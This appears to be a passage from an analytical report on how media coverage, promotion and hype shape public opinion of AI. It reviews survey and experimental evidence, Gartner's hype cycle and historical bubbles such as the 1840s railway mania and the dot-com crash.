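Some of the correlations are also very weak. In *Artificial intelligence in veterinary education*, a survey of 338 students in Spain and Portugal, those who spent more time on social media each day had slightly more positive attitudes to AI. The correlation was 0.157, so even if it is entirely causal, social media use accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes (0.157 squared).

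Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a random panel of US adults to compare views of AI scientists with views of other scientists. Political ideology and eight kinds of media use together explained 49% of the variation in views of climate science, but only 16.5% for AI science in 2024 and 6.7% in 2025. The researchers had measured media habits in March 2023, almost two years before the last survey. The age of the data is probably not the main reason for the low figure for AI science, because the same data still explained about 38% of the variation in views of science in general.

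These numbers don't prove that the media have little effect on opinions of AI. If every channel ran the same frightening story, all their viewers might become more worried, but a survey would find no difference between the channels' audiences.

According to Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future* (2026), media framing strongly influences expectations of AI. But the research it announces examined press narratives, so it can't measure the effect on readers.

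### What the experiments tested

Experiments avoid these problems by randomly assigning what each person sees, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested frightening headlines about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested wording that makes AI sound human. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise and emotion*, tested negative posts about AI on the Chinese platform Weibo.

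Other experiments used similar methods but didn't ask about AI. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested summaries about health topics. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) paid people to follow creators during an election campaign. Their results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary.

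| Experiment | Opinions tested | Participants | Exposure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | AI | 10,800 in the US and Britain | Five headlines, once | Belief that AI could cause catastrophe rose 0.25–0.28 on a 5-point scale |
| Hou and colleagues | AI | 815 in the US | 7–8 pages, once | Little or none from humanlike wording |
| Liu and colleagues | AI | 102 students in China | 24 posts in 30 minutes | Rated usefulness 0.19 higher after expert posts and 0.31 higher after more emotional ones, on a 7-point scale |
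| Xu and colleagues | Health topics | 2,004 in the US | One page of search results, in a study lasting about 4.5 minutes | Attitudes moved about 0.4 towards the summary on a 6-point scale |
| Chmel and colleagues | US politics | 4,716 in the US, aged 18–45 | Five creators for over four months | 0.1–0.2 standard deviations |

### A frightening article can change opinions of AI

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the texts would differ only in content. Each participant saw five texts about catastrophe, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none.

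Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The rise of 0.25 points on a five-point scale is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one step while the rest stayed the same. When the researchers used a ten-point scale, the rise was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent evidence that people became less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Because the paper focuses on headlines about catastrophe, it is better evidence about alarming coverage than about promotion. It also measured beliefs about risk, and people can come to fear AI more without finding chatbots less useful.

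Hou and colleagues tested the common complaint that hype phrases such as "how they think" mislead people by making software sound human. They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 readers answered questions about AI before and after reading the articles. The researchers dropped anyone who did badly on a reading test.

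The wording made little difference. The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two explanations, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. When they combined the data for both technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views of AI's impact on society, and were inconclusive on the other. Cutting humanlike phrases from a news story may still make it more accurate, but it probably won't change readers' opinions right away.

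The remaining 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they rated AI's impact on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't, which is strong evidence of a change but doesn't measure its size. This part of the study only compared people's answers before and after reading, so its evidence is weaker than a comparison with a control group would provide. The articles didn't noticeably change what people thought about AI replacing human workers, which suggests that a text can change one opinion of AI without changing others.

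Liu and colleagues asked students directly how useful they think AI is. All 24 of the study's invented posts were negative about AI, yet students rated AI as more useful after posts from apparent experts (4.77 out of 7) than after posts from other popular accounts (4.58). Ratings were also higher after very emotional posts (4.83) than after calmer ones (4.52).

The researchers suggest that the students distrusted the experts and reacted against them. A simpler explanation is that an expert's warning makes AI sound powerful, as Vinsel argues about "criti-hype". Either explanation fits the results. The experiment also had no group that read neutral posts or no posts, so all the negative posts may have lowered opinions of AI, some less than others. And each invented account had its own posts, so the wording may explain some of the difference in effect between experts and other people.

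In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people rated positive newspaper articles about factory robots more favourably than negative ones. Because they were rating the articles, this result doesn't show whether the articles persuaded them. A reader can notice that an article is slanted, or enjoy it, without wanting to work beside a robot.

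None of the three experiments on AI in the table followed people beyond a single session. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a review of longer studies, which concluded that the effects of news framing "persist beyond initial exposure". That is a reason to expect some lasting influence, but the review was about news in general, and a reassuring story about AI could weaken the effect of a frightening one read earlier.

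### Search summaries and creators can change other opinions

Xu and colleagues showed people a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages had an AI-generated summary of either the benefits or the harms. The summaries only repeated information from the results on the same page, but shifted people's attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either.

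Most American adults read AI search summaries, so a one-sided summary about AI might affect many people. The effect could be smaller than it was for sweeteners, because people may have firmer opinions about AI and may not trust an AI company's product to assess AI fairly. It could also be larger for people who know little about the subject, since the summaries of benefits were more persuasive to them.

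Chmel and colleagues have the best evidence on repeated exposure to creators. They asked some participants to follow five left-leaning creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. One group received only the recommendations, which had a modest effect on what they watched. Another group could also earn $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' non-political content, and typically watched 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

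People who followed the left-leaning creators moved to the left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with people who followed non-political creators. A change of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to further left than 54% of it. The effect was still visible in January 2025, when following the left-leaning creators had raised donations to liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points, compared with following non-political creators or receiving no new content. The effects were largest among people who trusted the creators and felt connected to them.

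Creators who rarely discussed politics changed opinions about as much as those who discussed it constantly, so each political video from the first group probably had more influence. This matters for AI because Microsoft and Build American AI both hired lifestyle creators. But the study's participants followed five creators with similar politics for months, whereas a follower may see only one sponsored video about a chatbot.

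*What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?* (Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave, 2026) reports another experiment, which had young adults at an American university watch political content on TikTok. Watching it made them feel worse but didn't seem to change their political attitudes. Chmel and colleagues note that the study lasted a month, which may have been too short for viewers to come to trust the creators.

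Influencers can also sell products. Hayes and Golan combined 39 experiments with 13,766 participants and found that influencers were more effective than advertisements featuring only the brand, but no more effective than celebrities. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, a review of 61 papers by Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, found that disclosing a payment made people more likely to recognize an advertisement and resist it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. If AI advertisements work the same way, an influencer who hides the disclosure in a long hashtag may be more persuasive than one who discloses the payment at the start of the video. None of this research tested whether an advertisement for a chatbot changes what people think of AI in general.

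### A campaign can work without showing up in the polls

Suppose a campaign reaches 30% of adults and increases the share of them who call AI useful by 3 percentage points. If nobody else changes their mind, the national figure rises by

0.30 × 3 = 0.9 points

Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and weighting makes the real margin larger, so the survey couldn't reliably detect the change. Pew would also need a survey from before the campaign for comparison, and the margin on the difference between the two would be about 2.3 points. To reduce that margin to 0.9 points, each survey would need about 23,700 people.

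A flat national poll is weak evidence that promotion doesn't work. A poll can look flat even if a campaign has raised the national figure by 0.9 points. In the United States, that rise would mean more than two million adults had changed their minds, which could be well worth paying for. Opposing messages can hide even larger effects. If critics reach 20% of adults and move them 4 points the other way, they lower the national figure by 0.8 points, leaving a net rise of only 0.1.

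The same arithmetic can test claims that the media caused a large change in opinion. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points, from 38% to 52%, in the months after ChatGPT's release. If news coverage was the only cause and reached 80% of adults, it must have raised concern among them by 17.5 points on average. A single exposure with as large an effect as Xu and colleagues' summaries would not be enough, because it would raise concern by about 10 points, from 38% to 48%, assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. Months of coverage could have had a larger effect than one page of search results, but other causes probably contributed too.

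### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

Two Swiss surveys cover the same period. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,514 people in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in July and August 2023, after it. They set quotas and weighted the answers to match the Swiss population. Both times, they asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make seven kinds of decision, from identifying fake news to releasing prisoners.

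| Average across the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| AI "definitely acceptable" | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Acceptance of AI fell while its share of Swiss news roughly tripled. Baumann and colleagues think that stories about made-up answers and biased systems probably contributed, but they say their study doesn't establish the cause. By the second survey, 45% of the respondents had tried ChatGPT, so some may have become more sceptical because of their own experience. The public and Swiss politicians were also talking about AI more. Because all of this happened across the whole country at once, the researchers had no comparable group that had missed the news.

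Switzerland's language regions come closest to such a group, because they have different news media. French speakers became significantly less accepting of AI in medical decisions, and the gap between them and German speakers widened. The researchers suspect that differences in coverage explain part of this, but they didn't analyse the articles. Comparing French and German coverage would test this better, although the two regions also differ in other ways.

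Interviewing the same people repeatedly doesn't remove the problem either. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed staff at Chinese science museums through four rounds of interviews between 2023 and 2026. The staff often explained their changing views by describing particular experiences with AI at work, but the researchers say they can't separate the effect of those experiences from that of AI's growing acceptance in society.

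### Direct use, jobs, party and distrust

Using AI can change people's preferences even without media coverage. In experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the preference may not have lasted.

Long-term use doesn't necessarily make people like AI more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. They reported becoming more dependent on AI, while both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened. Perhaps they stopped having strong feelings about it once it became routine. The study was small, but it suggests that pollsters shouldn't treat dependence as a sign of approval.

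Direct use is a better explanation for the Swiss result than for the American one, because far fewer Americans had tried ChatGPT by the time concern jumped there.

Fear for jobs may influence people more than fear of catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. This fits the polls in which people worried about their family's jobs are more pessimistic about AI, though mobilizing people isn't the same as changing their opinion.

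However, media coverage can cause some of the fear for jobs. Someone who has never lost work to AI may fear for their job because of a news story about layoffs. If researchers compare only people who are equally worried about their jobs, they remove part of the story's effect and may wrongly conclude that the news doesn't affect opinion.

Party loyalty explains little of the overall level of concern about AI. In the study by Walter and colleagues, ideology alone explained 7% of the variation in views of AI science in 2024 and 2% in 2025. On a five-point scale, the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points in 2025, compared with 1.32 for climate science in 2023. Party seems to matter more for whom people trust to regulate AI, since Democrats and Republicans switched positions on that question after the presidency passed from one party to the other.

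Distrust can affect opinion directly and also determine whether hype works. Walter and colleagues found that Americans rated AI scientists 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness in 2025, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. They didn't ask about AI companies, which Americans may well trust less. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI were more easily persuaded by summaries of benefits. A promotional video may therefore sway only people who already trust AI.

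News and conversation remain the most plausible main cause of the jump in American concern about AI in 2023. Fear for jobs is better supported than either as a reason for today's pessimism about the future, and direct experience is better supported as a reason people call chatbots useful. How much each contributes is unknown, partly because the news affects people's fears about jobs and their trust in companies.

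### Does overselling backfire?

Exaggerated promises could turn people against AI if the product disappoints them. Suppose two people each save two hours a week with the same chatbot. If an advertisement promised the first person ten hours and a friend told the second to expect one hour, the first may feel cheated and the second pleasantly surprised.

High expectations can also prevent disappointment, because people may see the benefits they expect. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down. Overselling is therefore more likely to backfire when the failure is obvious, such as when someone buys a course sold with a promise of $3,000 a month and earns nothing. Even obvious mistakes don't put everyone off. Many Americans have caught a chatbot making things up, but most users still say chatbots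 make them more productive.

Swiss acceptance fell after a surge of excitement and after many people had tried ChatGPT, so the hype may have backfired. But the survey asked about decisions such as granting loans, ending medical therapy and releasing prisoners, and few respondents can have seen ChatGPT make those. They may have applied their experience of its mistakes to AI in general, or they may have read about biased systems in the news.

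Vicsek and colleagues describe earlier AI "winters", when disappointment with the technology's limits followed periods of high expectations. In the early 2020s, a few commentators thought another winter might be coming, and then ChatGPT appeared. This history suggests that excitement about AI can collapse and recover, but it doesn't show whether hype left people with a lower opinion of AI than they would otherwise have had.

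An experiment could test whether overselling a chatbot backfires by randomly assigning people to receive a modest, accurate or exaggerated description of it, then having them all use it for the same tasks. If overselling backfires, the group given the exaggerated description should have the lowest opinion of the chatbot a few months later. The researchers should also ask whom people blame, because someone might stop trusting the creator who recommended a chatbot but keep using it.

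Promotion can also cause a backlash without disappointing anyone. Critics of OpenAI's retreat mostly objected to things other than claims about what ChatGPT can do, so more modest claims would probably not have satisfied them.

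## The hype cycle as a model, and whether AI fits it

In the hype cycle, a model from the consultancy Gartner, expectations of a technology surge, collapse and then recover to a steady level. If the model is right, any disappointment caused by overselling a technology may be temporary. People in the technology industry often use the model to argue that a slump in enthusiasm for AI would be normal and would pass.

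### Five phases

Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995, after noticing that one technology craze after another seemed to follow the same pattern. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe what happens in each phase:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
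2. Peak of inflated expectations: the media speculate about how the technology will change the world, and start-ups rush in. The first products are expensive and hard to use, and almost nobody has adopted them.
3. Trough of disillusionment: early trials fail in public, and the media lose interest except for a few cautionary tales. Some suppliers close or merge, while others improve their products.
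4. Slope of enlightenment: more organizations learn what the technology is good for. Adoption often starts well below 5% of the potential market and grows.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream adoption begins, typically when about 30% of the target audience has taken up the technology.

Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise in expectations mainly to the media, and the second rise to better products and wider use. They advise companies not to adopt a technology just because it is fashionable, or to ignore one just because it has disappointed people. This advice is sensible even if most technologies don't follow the curve.

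Gartner publishes about 100 hype cycle charts a year, covering some 1,900 technologies, according to *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018). Its analysts place each technology by consensus, based mostly on the amount of hype early in the cycle and on the technology's maturity later. Lee Rainie of Pew Research Center said the cycle is "not specifically based on data", but that Gartner's judgements often match those of other elite observers. That agreement is only weak support, since experts who read the same news can easily make the same mistake.

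The definitions have also changed. Linden and Fenn put the peak when hardly anyone has adopted the technology, whereas Gartner now describes it as a time of increasing product usage but still "more hype than proof".

### Adding a bell curve to an S-curve

Researchers usually treat the hype cycle as the sum of two curves. A bell curve represents early excitement, which rises and then dies away. An S-curve represents the technology's maturity, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. One way to write expectations *E* at time *t* is

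*E*(*t*) = *A* · exp(−(*t* − *t*₀)² / 2*s*²) + *M* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*t* − *t*₁)))

where exp(*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. *A* is the height of the bell curve, *t*₀ is the year it peaks and *s* is its width. *M* is the level at which the S-curve settles, *t*₁ is the year it gets halfway there and *k* is how steeply it climbs.

The table shows the result if excitement peaks at 80 points in year 2, maturity rises toward 50 points and reaches 25 in year 6, and *s* and *k* are both 1.

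| Year | Excitement | Maturity | Expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 6 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 10 | 0 | 49 | 49 |

Expectations peak at 81, fall to 14 and recover to nearly 50, as Gartner's chart would suggest. But other values produce different curves. If *A* is zero, expectations grow steadily without a peak, and if *M* is zero, they never recover. If maturity arrives four years sooner, with *t*₁ at year 2, expectations fall from about 106 to about 49 and stay there, so there is almost no trough.

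The equation has six adjustable numbers, so it can fit many histories after the fact, including successes, failures and full cycles. Fitting it to ten yearly measurements leaves only four degrees of freedom for testing whether the fit means anything.

The equation is even less useful for forecasting. At the peak in the example, maturity contributes only 1 of the 81 points, so an analyst with data up to that year would know almost nothing about *M*, *k* and *t*₁, which determine whether the technology recovers. Even a long slump wouldn't show whether the technology had failed for good, because expectations in year 10 would also be practically zero if *t*₁ were year 20.

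Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, tried to give the curve a firmer basis. In their model, the number of research papers published each year follows a bell curve. After a delay, the number of patents per year follows the running total of those papers, because inventors draw on all the knowledge accumulated so far. The heights of the two curves can't be compared directly, so the researchers set the peak for papers at 1 and the plateau for patents at 0.5. The depth of the trough on their chart therefore depends partly on that choice.

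They tested the model on OLEDs, the light-emitting materials in many phone screens. Research took off in 1990 and patents in about 1995. As the model predicted, papers peaked and patents levelled off. But patents followed so soon after the research that the combined curve lacked a trough, the most distinctive part of the hype cycle. Papers and patents also measure what researchers and companies do, which may differ from what people expect of the technology.

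### How many technologies follow the curve?

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, examined Gartner's energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009, which included 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's treatment of three of these (tidal power, solar panels and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it) with the number of news articles and web searches about each. They strongly criticized Gartner's method and urged the company to base the curve on an equation that analysts could check against measurements. The comparison covered only three technologies from one industry, but it did use evidence from outside Gartner.

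In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies there too. They thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were still worth studying, but suggested looking for them within existing models of how technologies develop, with or without Gartner's model.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, published by his firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the start of his review. Of the technologies on the first chart, from 1995, object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarks on it, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had looked almost ready, took decades longer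 to mature.

In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten don't come back. If the fifth that complete the cycle are the four in ten that recover, about 50 of every 100 technologies fall into the trough (20 ÷ 0.4). Roughly 20 of those would recover and 30 would not.

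By contrast, *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites an analysis by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages before people widely accepted them. The two counts may have covered different technologies or defined a trough differently. Gartner's placements are also judgements, so either count may partly reflect how Gartner's analysts like to draw the curve. The exact figure of one in five is therefore uncertain, but Steinert's two studies and Mullany's review give more reason to doubt the cycle than to treat it as a rule.

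### Forgotten failures and missing measurements

Survivorship bias makes the hype cycle look more reliable than it is. In the example based on The Economist's figures, 50 technologies fell and 20 of them recovered. Those 20 are part of everyday life, and people enjoy retelling how critics wrote them off, but few remember the other 30. Gartner's charts probably also leave out many technologies that spread quietly, since its analysts look for ones that people are already talking about.

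Linden and Fenn allow for many exceptions. Text messaging went through the cycle so quickly that it bypassed the peak and the trough. Some technologies get stuck in the trough, become obsolete before they recover, or survive only in niche uses. "Phoenix" technologies repeatedly alternate between enthusiasm and disillusionment. A full cycle can take from two years to two decades. These observations are reasonable, but if all of them are consistent with the model, very little could count as evidence against it.

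Researchers also have no agreed way to measure expectations. Steinert and Leifer counted news articles and searches, Campani and Vaglio counted papers and patents, and Gartner's analysts use their judgement. The vertical axis of Gartner's 2003 chart shows "visibility", which can rise while expectations fall. A fatal accident involving a self-driving car, for example, would bring heavy coverage and make many people more pessimistic about the technology. Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that it is hard to say much definitively about the cycle because the data are "vibe-based".

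### Promises that help to make themselves true

Linden and Fenn call the early hype "vacuous", but sociologists who study expectations disagree. *The UK COVID-19 contact tracing app* explains that these sociologists regard promises as part of how innovation happens, because promises build alliances and secure funding. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) suggest "looking at the future" instead of into it, which means focusing more on what people do with a forecast now than on whether it will come true.

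The field's best-known statement is an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (2006). According to *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), it argues that promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) argued that promises also turn into requirements, and used the international race to develop high-definition television as an example.

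A start-up might promise investors a robot that can clean a hotel room within three years. It uses their money to hire good engineers, and a rival announces its own robot to keep up. A hotel chain then designs its new rooms around the robots. The start-up's forecast is now a deadline that many people need it to meet. The robot is more likely to work than if nobody had promised anything, but missing the deadline will also do more damage.

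Promises can harm a technology as well as help it. *Beyond the hype*, a study of AI in healthcare, notes that overly optimistic expectations can bring a field to a standstill once the hype subsides. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* similarly warns neuroscientists that expectations win them resources and allies, but unrealistic ones can threaten their research programmes. Brown and Michael found that people's expectations of health technologies had swung between revolutionary promise and despair. Their main example was xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, where people disputed the risks of rejection and of diseases passing from animals to humans.

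This work exposes a weakness in the equation. Because the equation only adds excitement to maturity, a bigger craze in it doesn't change how soon the technology matures or how useful it becomes. If promises bring in money and engineers, a larger *A* should lead to an earlier *t*₁ or a higher *M*, at least for technologies that can be made to work. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) makes a related criticism, that researchers have only sketched how the two curves interact.

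The sociologists give a better explanation than Gartner of why hype matters, but their theory is no better at forecasting. In their theory, promises can help or hurt a technology, and judging which is more likely requires knowing how well the technology works. Brown and Michael also point out that people tend to revise their memories of old expectations to fit what happened later, so anyone who draws a hype cycle from memory may do the same.

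### AI has at least four curves

Whether AI fits the hype cycle depends on whether the cycle is meant to describe investment, capability, use or public mood, because these have not moved together.

| Curve | Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Yearly capital spending by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | About $410 billion (2025) | $725 billion (forecast for 2026) |
| Capability | Record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 174 (November 2026) |
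| Use | US adults using ChatGPT | 18% had ever used it (July 2023) | 44% use it (February 2026) |
| Public mood | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (June 2026) |

The spending figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) and include some spending unrelated to AI. The capability index combines many AI tests into one scale. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set the new record. In September, Epoch had found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The mood figures come from Pew, and nearly all of the change they show happened by the summer of 2023. Gallup's surveys, however, show public mood falling again in 2026.

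AI is in a different phase on each curve. About half of American adults use chatbots, well past the 30% at which Linden and Fenn say the plateau begins. Investment is still climbing steeply, as it might before a peak. Judging by public mood alone, someone could say that AI has been in the trough since 2023, but its capabilities show no sign of one.

Treating AI as a single technology also causes problems. Fortune (2016) reported that Gartner's Mike Walker considered machine learning, the method behind today's chatbots, to be at peak hype. If he was right, a far higher peak came later. Linden and Fenn listed AI among the phoenix technologies in 2003, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also argues that hype can revive after it fades, whereas the cycle moves straight from one phase to the next. Repeated peaks describe AI's past better than a single one. But each extra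 peak adds another bell curve to the equation, with three more adjustable numbers, which makes the equation even easier to fit to any history.

In 2024, The Economist reported signs that a trough might be starting. Shares in Western AI companies had fallen by 10% in a month, and 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier that year. Investment and capability have since risen a great deal, but a crash is still possible. The economics commentator Noah Smith told The Economist he expected an expensive build-out, then a "huge bust", then a slow revival as people learned to use AI productively. Investors could lose a lot of money even as the models improve, because a data centre can be useful without earning back what it cost.

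The fall in public mood also doesn't look much like Gartner's disillusionment, which sets in when a technology fails to live up to its promises. Some Americans find chatbots unreliable, but many others worry about losing their jobs to AI, which would have to work well to replace them. Better products lift expectations out of the trough on Gartner's curve, but better AI could worsen the mood among people who fear for their jobs.

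## How AI compares with earlier promoted technologies

People who call AI "hype" may mean that investors will lose money, that the technology won't do what its makers promise, or that the public won't want it. Several heavily promoted technologies have had only one of these outcomes, but Gartner's single curve of expectations doesn't distinguish between the three.

| Technology | Did investors lose money? | Did the technology fail? | Did the public reject it? |
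|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Yes, shares fell 64% | No | No |
| The internet, 1990s | Yes, the Nasdaq index fell 78% | No | No |
| Perceptrons, from 1958 | Few private investors were involved | Yes, for decades | Most people never met one |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Many did | Partly | Most people never met one |
| Genetically modified (GM) food, 1990s | Not in general | No | Yes, in Europe |
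| Cryptocurrency, from 2017 | Many did | Partly, since few people pay with it | Most Americans never bought any |
| The metaverse, from 2021 | Meta spent heavily, but its shares recovered | It fell far short of the promises | Most people ignored it |

### Railways worked, but investors lost money

In 1844 and 1845, promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies in Britain and looked for investors mainly through newspapers. *The Role of the Media in a Bubble* (Campbell, Turner and Walker, 2012) reports that railway companies paid an estimated £14,000 a week for advertisements in the *Railway Times*, which was sympathetic to the industry. Emily Brontë, who handled her sisters' investments, read every paragraph and advertisement about railways that she could find in the newspapers.

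British railway investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, which *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Andrew Odlyzko, 2010) estimates was 7.3% of GDP. An index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares that the company first sold for £50. They rose to £120 but were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

Meanwhile, the railways themselves kept growing.

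| Year | Miles in service | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | £26.4 million | £2,530 |

Railway revenue doubled between 1845 and 1850, but the network grew faster, so revenue per mile fell. Odlyzko found that the new lines cost about 50% more than planned and that revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. Running the trains took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40%.

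Suppose a company planned to spend £1 million on a line and earn a 7% profit, about the official forecast for lines of the time. It would need revenue of about £117,000 a year, £47,000 for running costs and £70,000 for profit. If the line instead cost £1.5 million and revenue was 35% lower, at £76,000, half of that revenue would go on running costs. The remaining £38,000 would be a return of 2.5%, less than the roughly 3% investors could get from government bonds.

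The public could try a train fairly cheaply. An 1844 law capped third-class fares at a penny a mile and entitled passengers to a covered coach on at least one train a day in each direction, according to *Fares fare* by the National Railway Museum's Hollowood. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, in the Irish Statute Book, also required seats and an average speed of at least 12 miles an hour. A 20-mile trip cost up to 20 pence, about a day and a half's income for someone on the average of £20 a year. Many people earned less than that, so they could afford even the cheap trains only occasionally.

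There were no opinion polls in the 1840s, but people's behaviour suggests they liked railways. Passengers spent £3.1 million on fares in 1843 and £6.5 million in 1850, and towns often celebrated a new line with parades and fireworks. Early fears that passengers would suffocate in tunnels had mostly faded by the mid-1840s. In 1855, The Economist called the railways "an honour to our age and country" but also "great failures" commercially.

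Promotion's role in the losses is less clear. Odlyzko blames a "collective hallucination" about demand, assisted by promoters who manipulated public perception. Campbell and colleagues compared the tone and amount of press coverage with the weekly prices of 591 railway stocks. They found that coverage responded to the market, but they found no evidence that favourable coverage raised prices or that critical editorials in The Times lowered them. Readers may have learned facts from the press without being swayed by its enthusiasm. The study measured share prices, so it doesn't show whether the press made people think better of trains.

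Researchers disagree about whether the mania was irrational. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, found that very few investors were naive, and Campbell argues that a bubble didn't cause the rise and fall in prices. But experienced investors can also misjudge demand, and Odlyzko's figures show that forecasts were much too high.

Railway shares had also soared and crashed in the 1830s, but a few years later many of those lines were paying good dividends, so the crash looked like a mistake. Odlyzko argues that this made investors too confident in the 1840s. Even the critics mostly warned that Britain would run out of money to build the lines, and many believed the finished lines would be profitable. Their warnings may therefore have encouraged people to invest, much as Vinsel says critics of a technology can end up promoting it.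 Someone who isn't worried about a possible AI crash because the internet recovered from one could be making the same mistake as the investors of the 1840s.

### Americans liked the internet before the crash

Internet companies also exaggerated demand. Executives at the telecommunications company WorldCom said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than 12-fold a year. Independent measurements showed growth closer to a doubling every year. Building long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost on the order of $100 billion, according to Odlyzko, and much of the capacity was not needed at first. The Nasdaq share index, which includes many technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

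News coverage may not have caused this bubble either. Campbell and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Bhattacharya and others, which found that media hype doesn't explain the rise and fall in internet share prices.

People needed a computer to try the internet, and one usually cost more than $1,000, but many could use one at work, school or a library. The internet provider AOL mailed discs offering free trials, and from December 1996 it charged $19.95 a month for unlimited use.

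Pew Research Center's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports that in 1999, less than a year before the dot-com crash, 69% of Americans surveyed called the internet a change for the better. The share was 71% for email, 87% for the computer and only 48% for nuclear energy. Among adults under 50, 75% called the internet a change for the better, compared with 51% of those aged 65 and over. Another Pew survey found that 61% of Americans liked computers and technology and only 6% disliked them, almost the same as in the mid-1990s.

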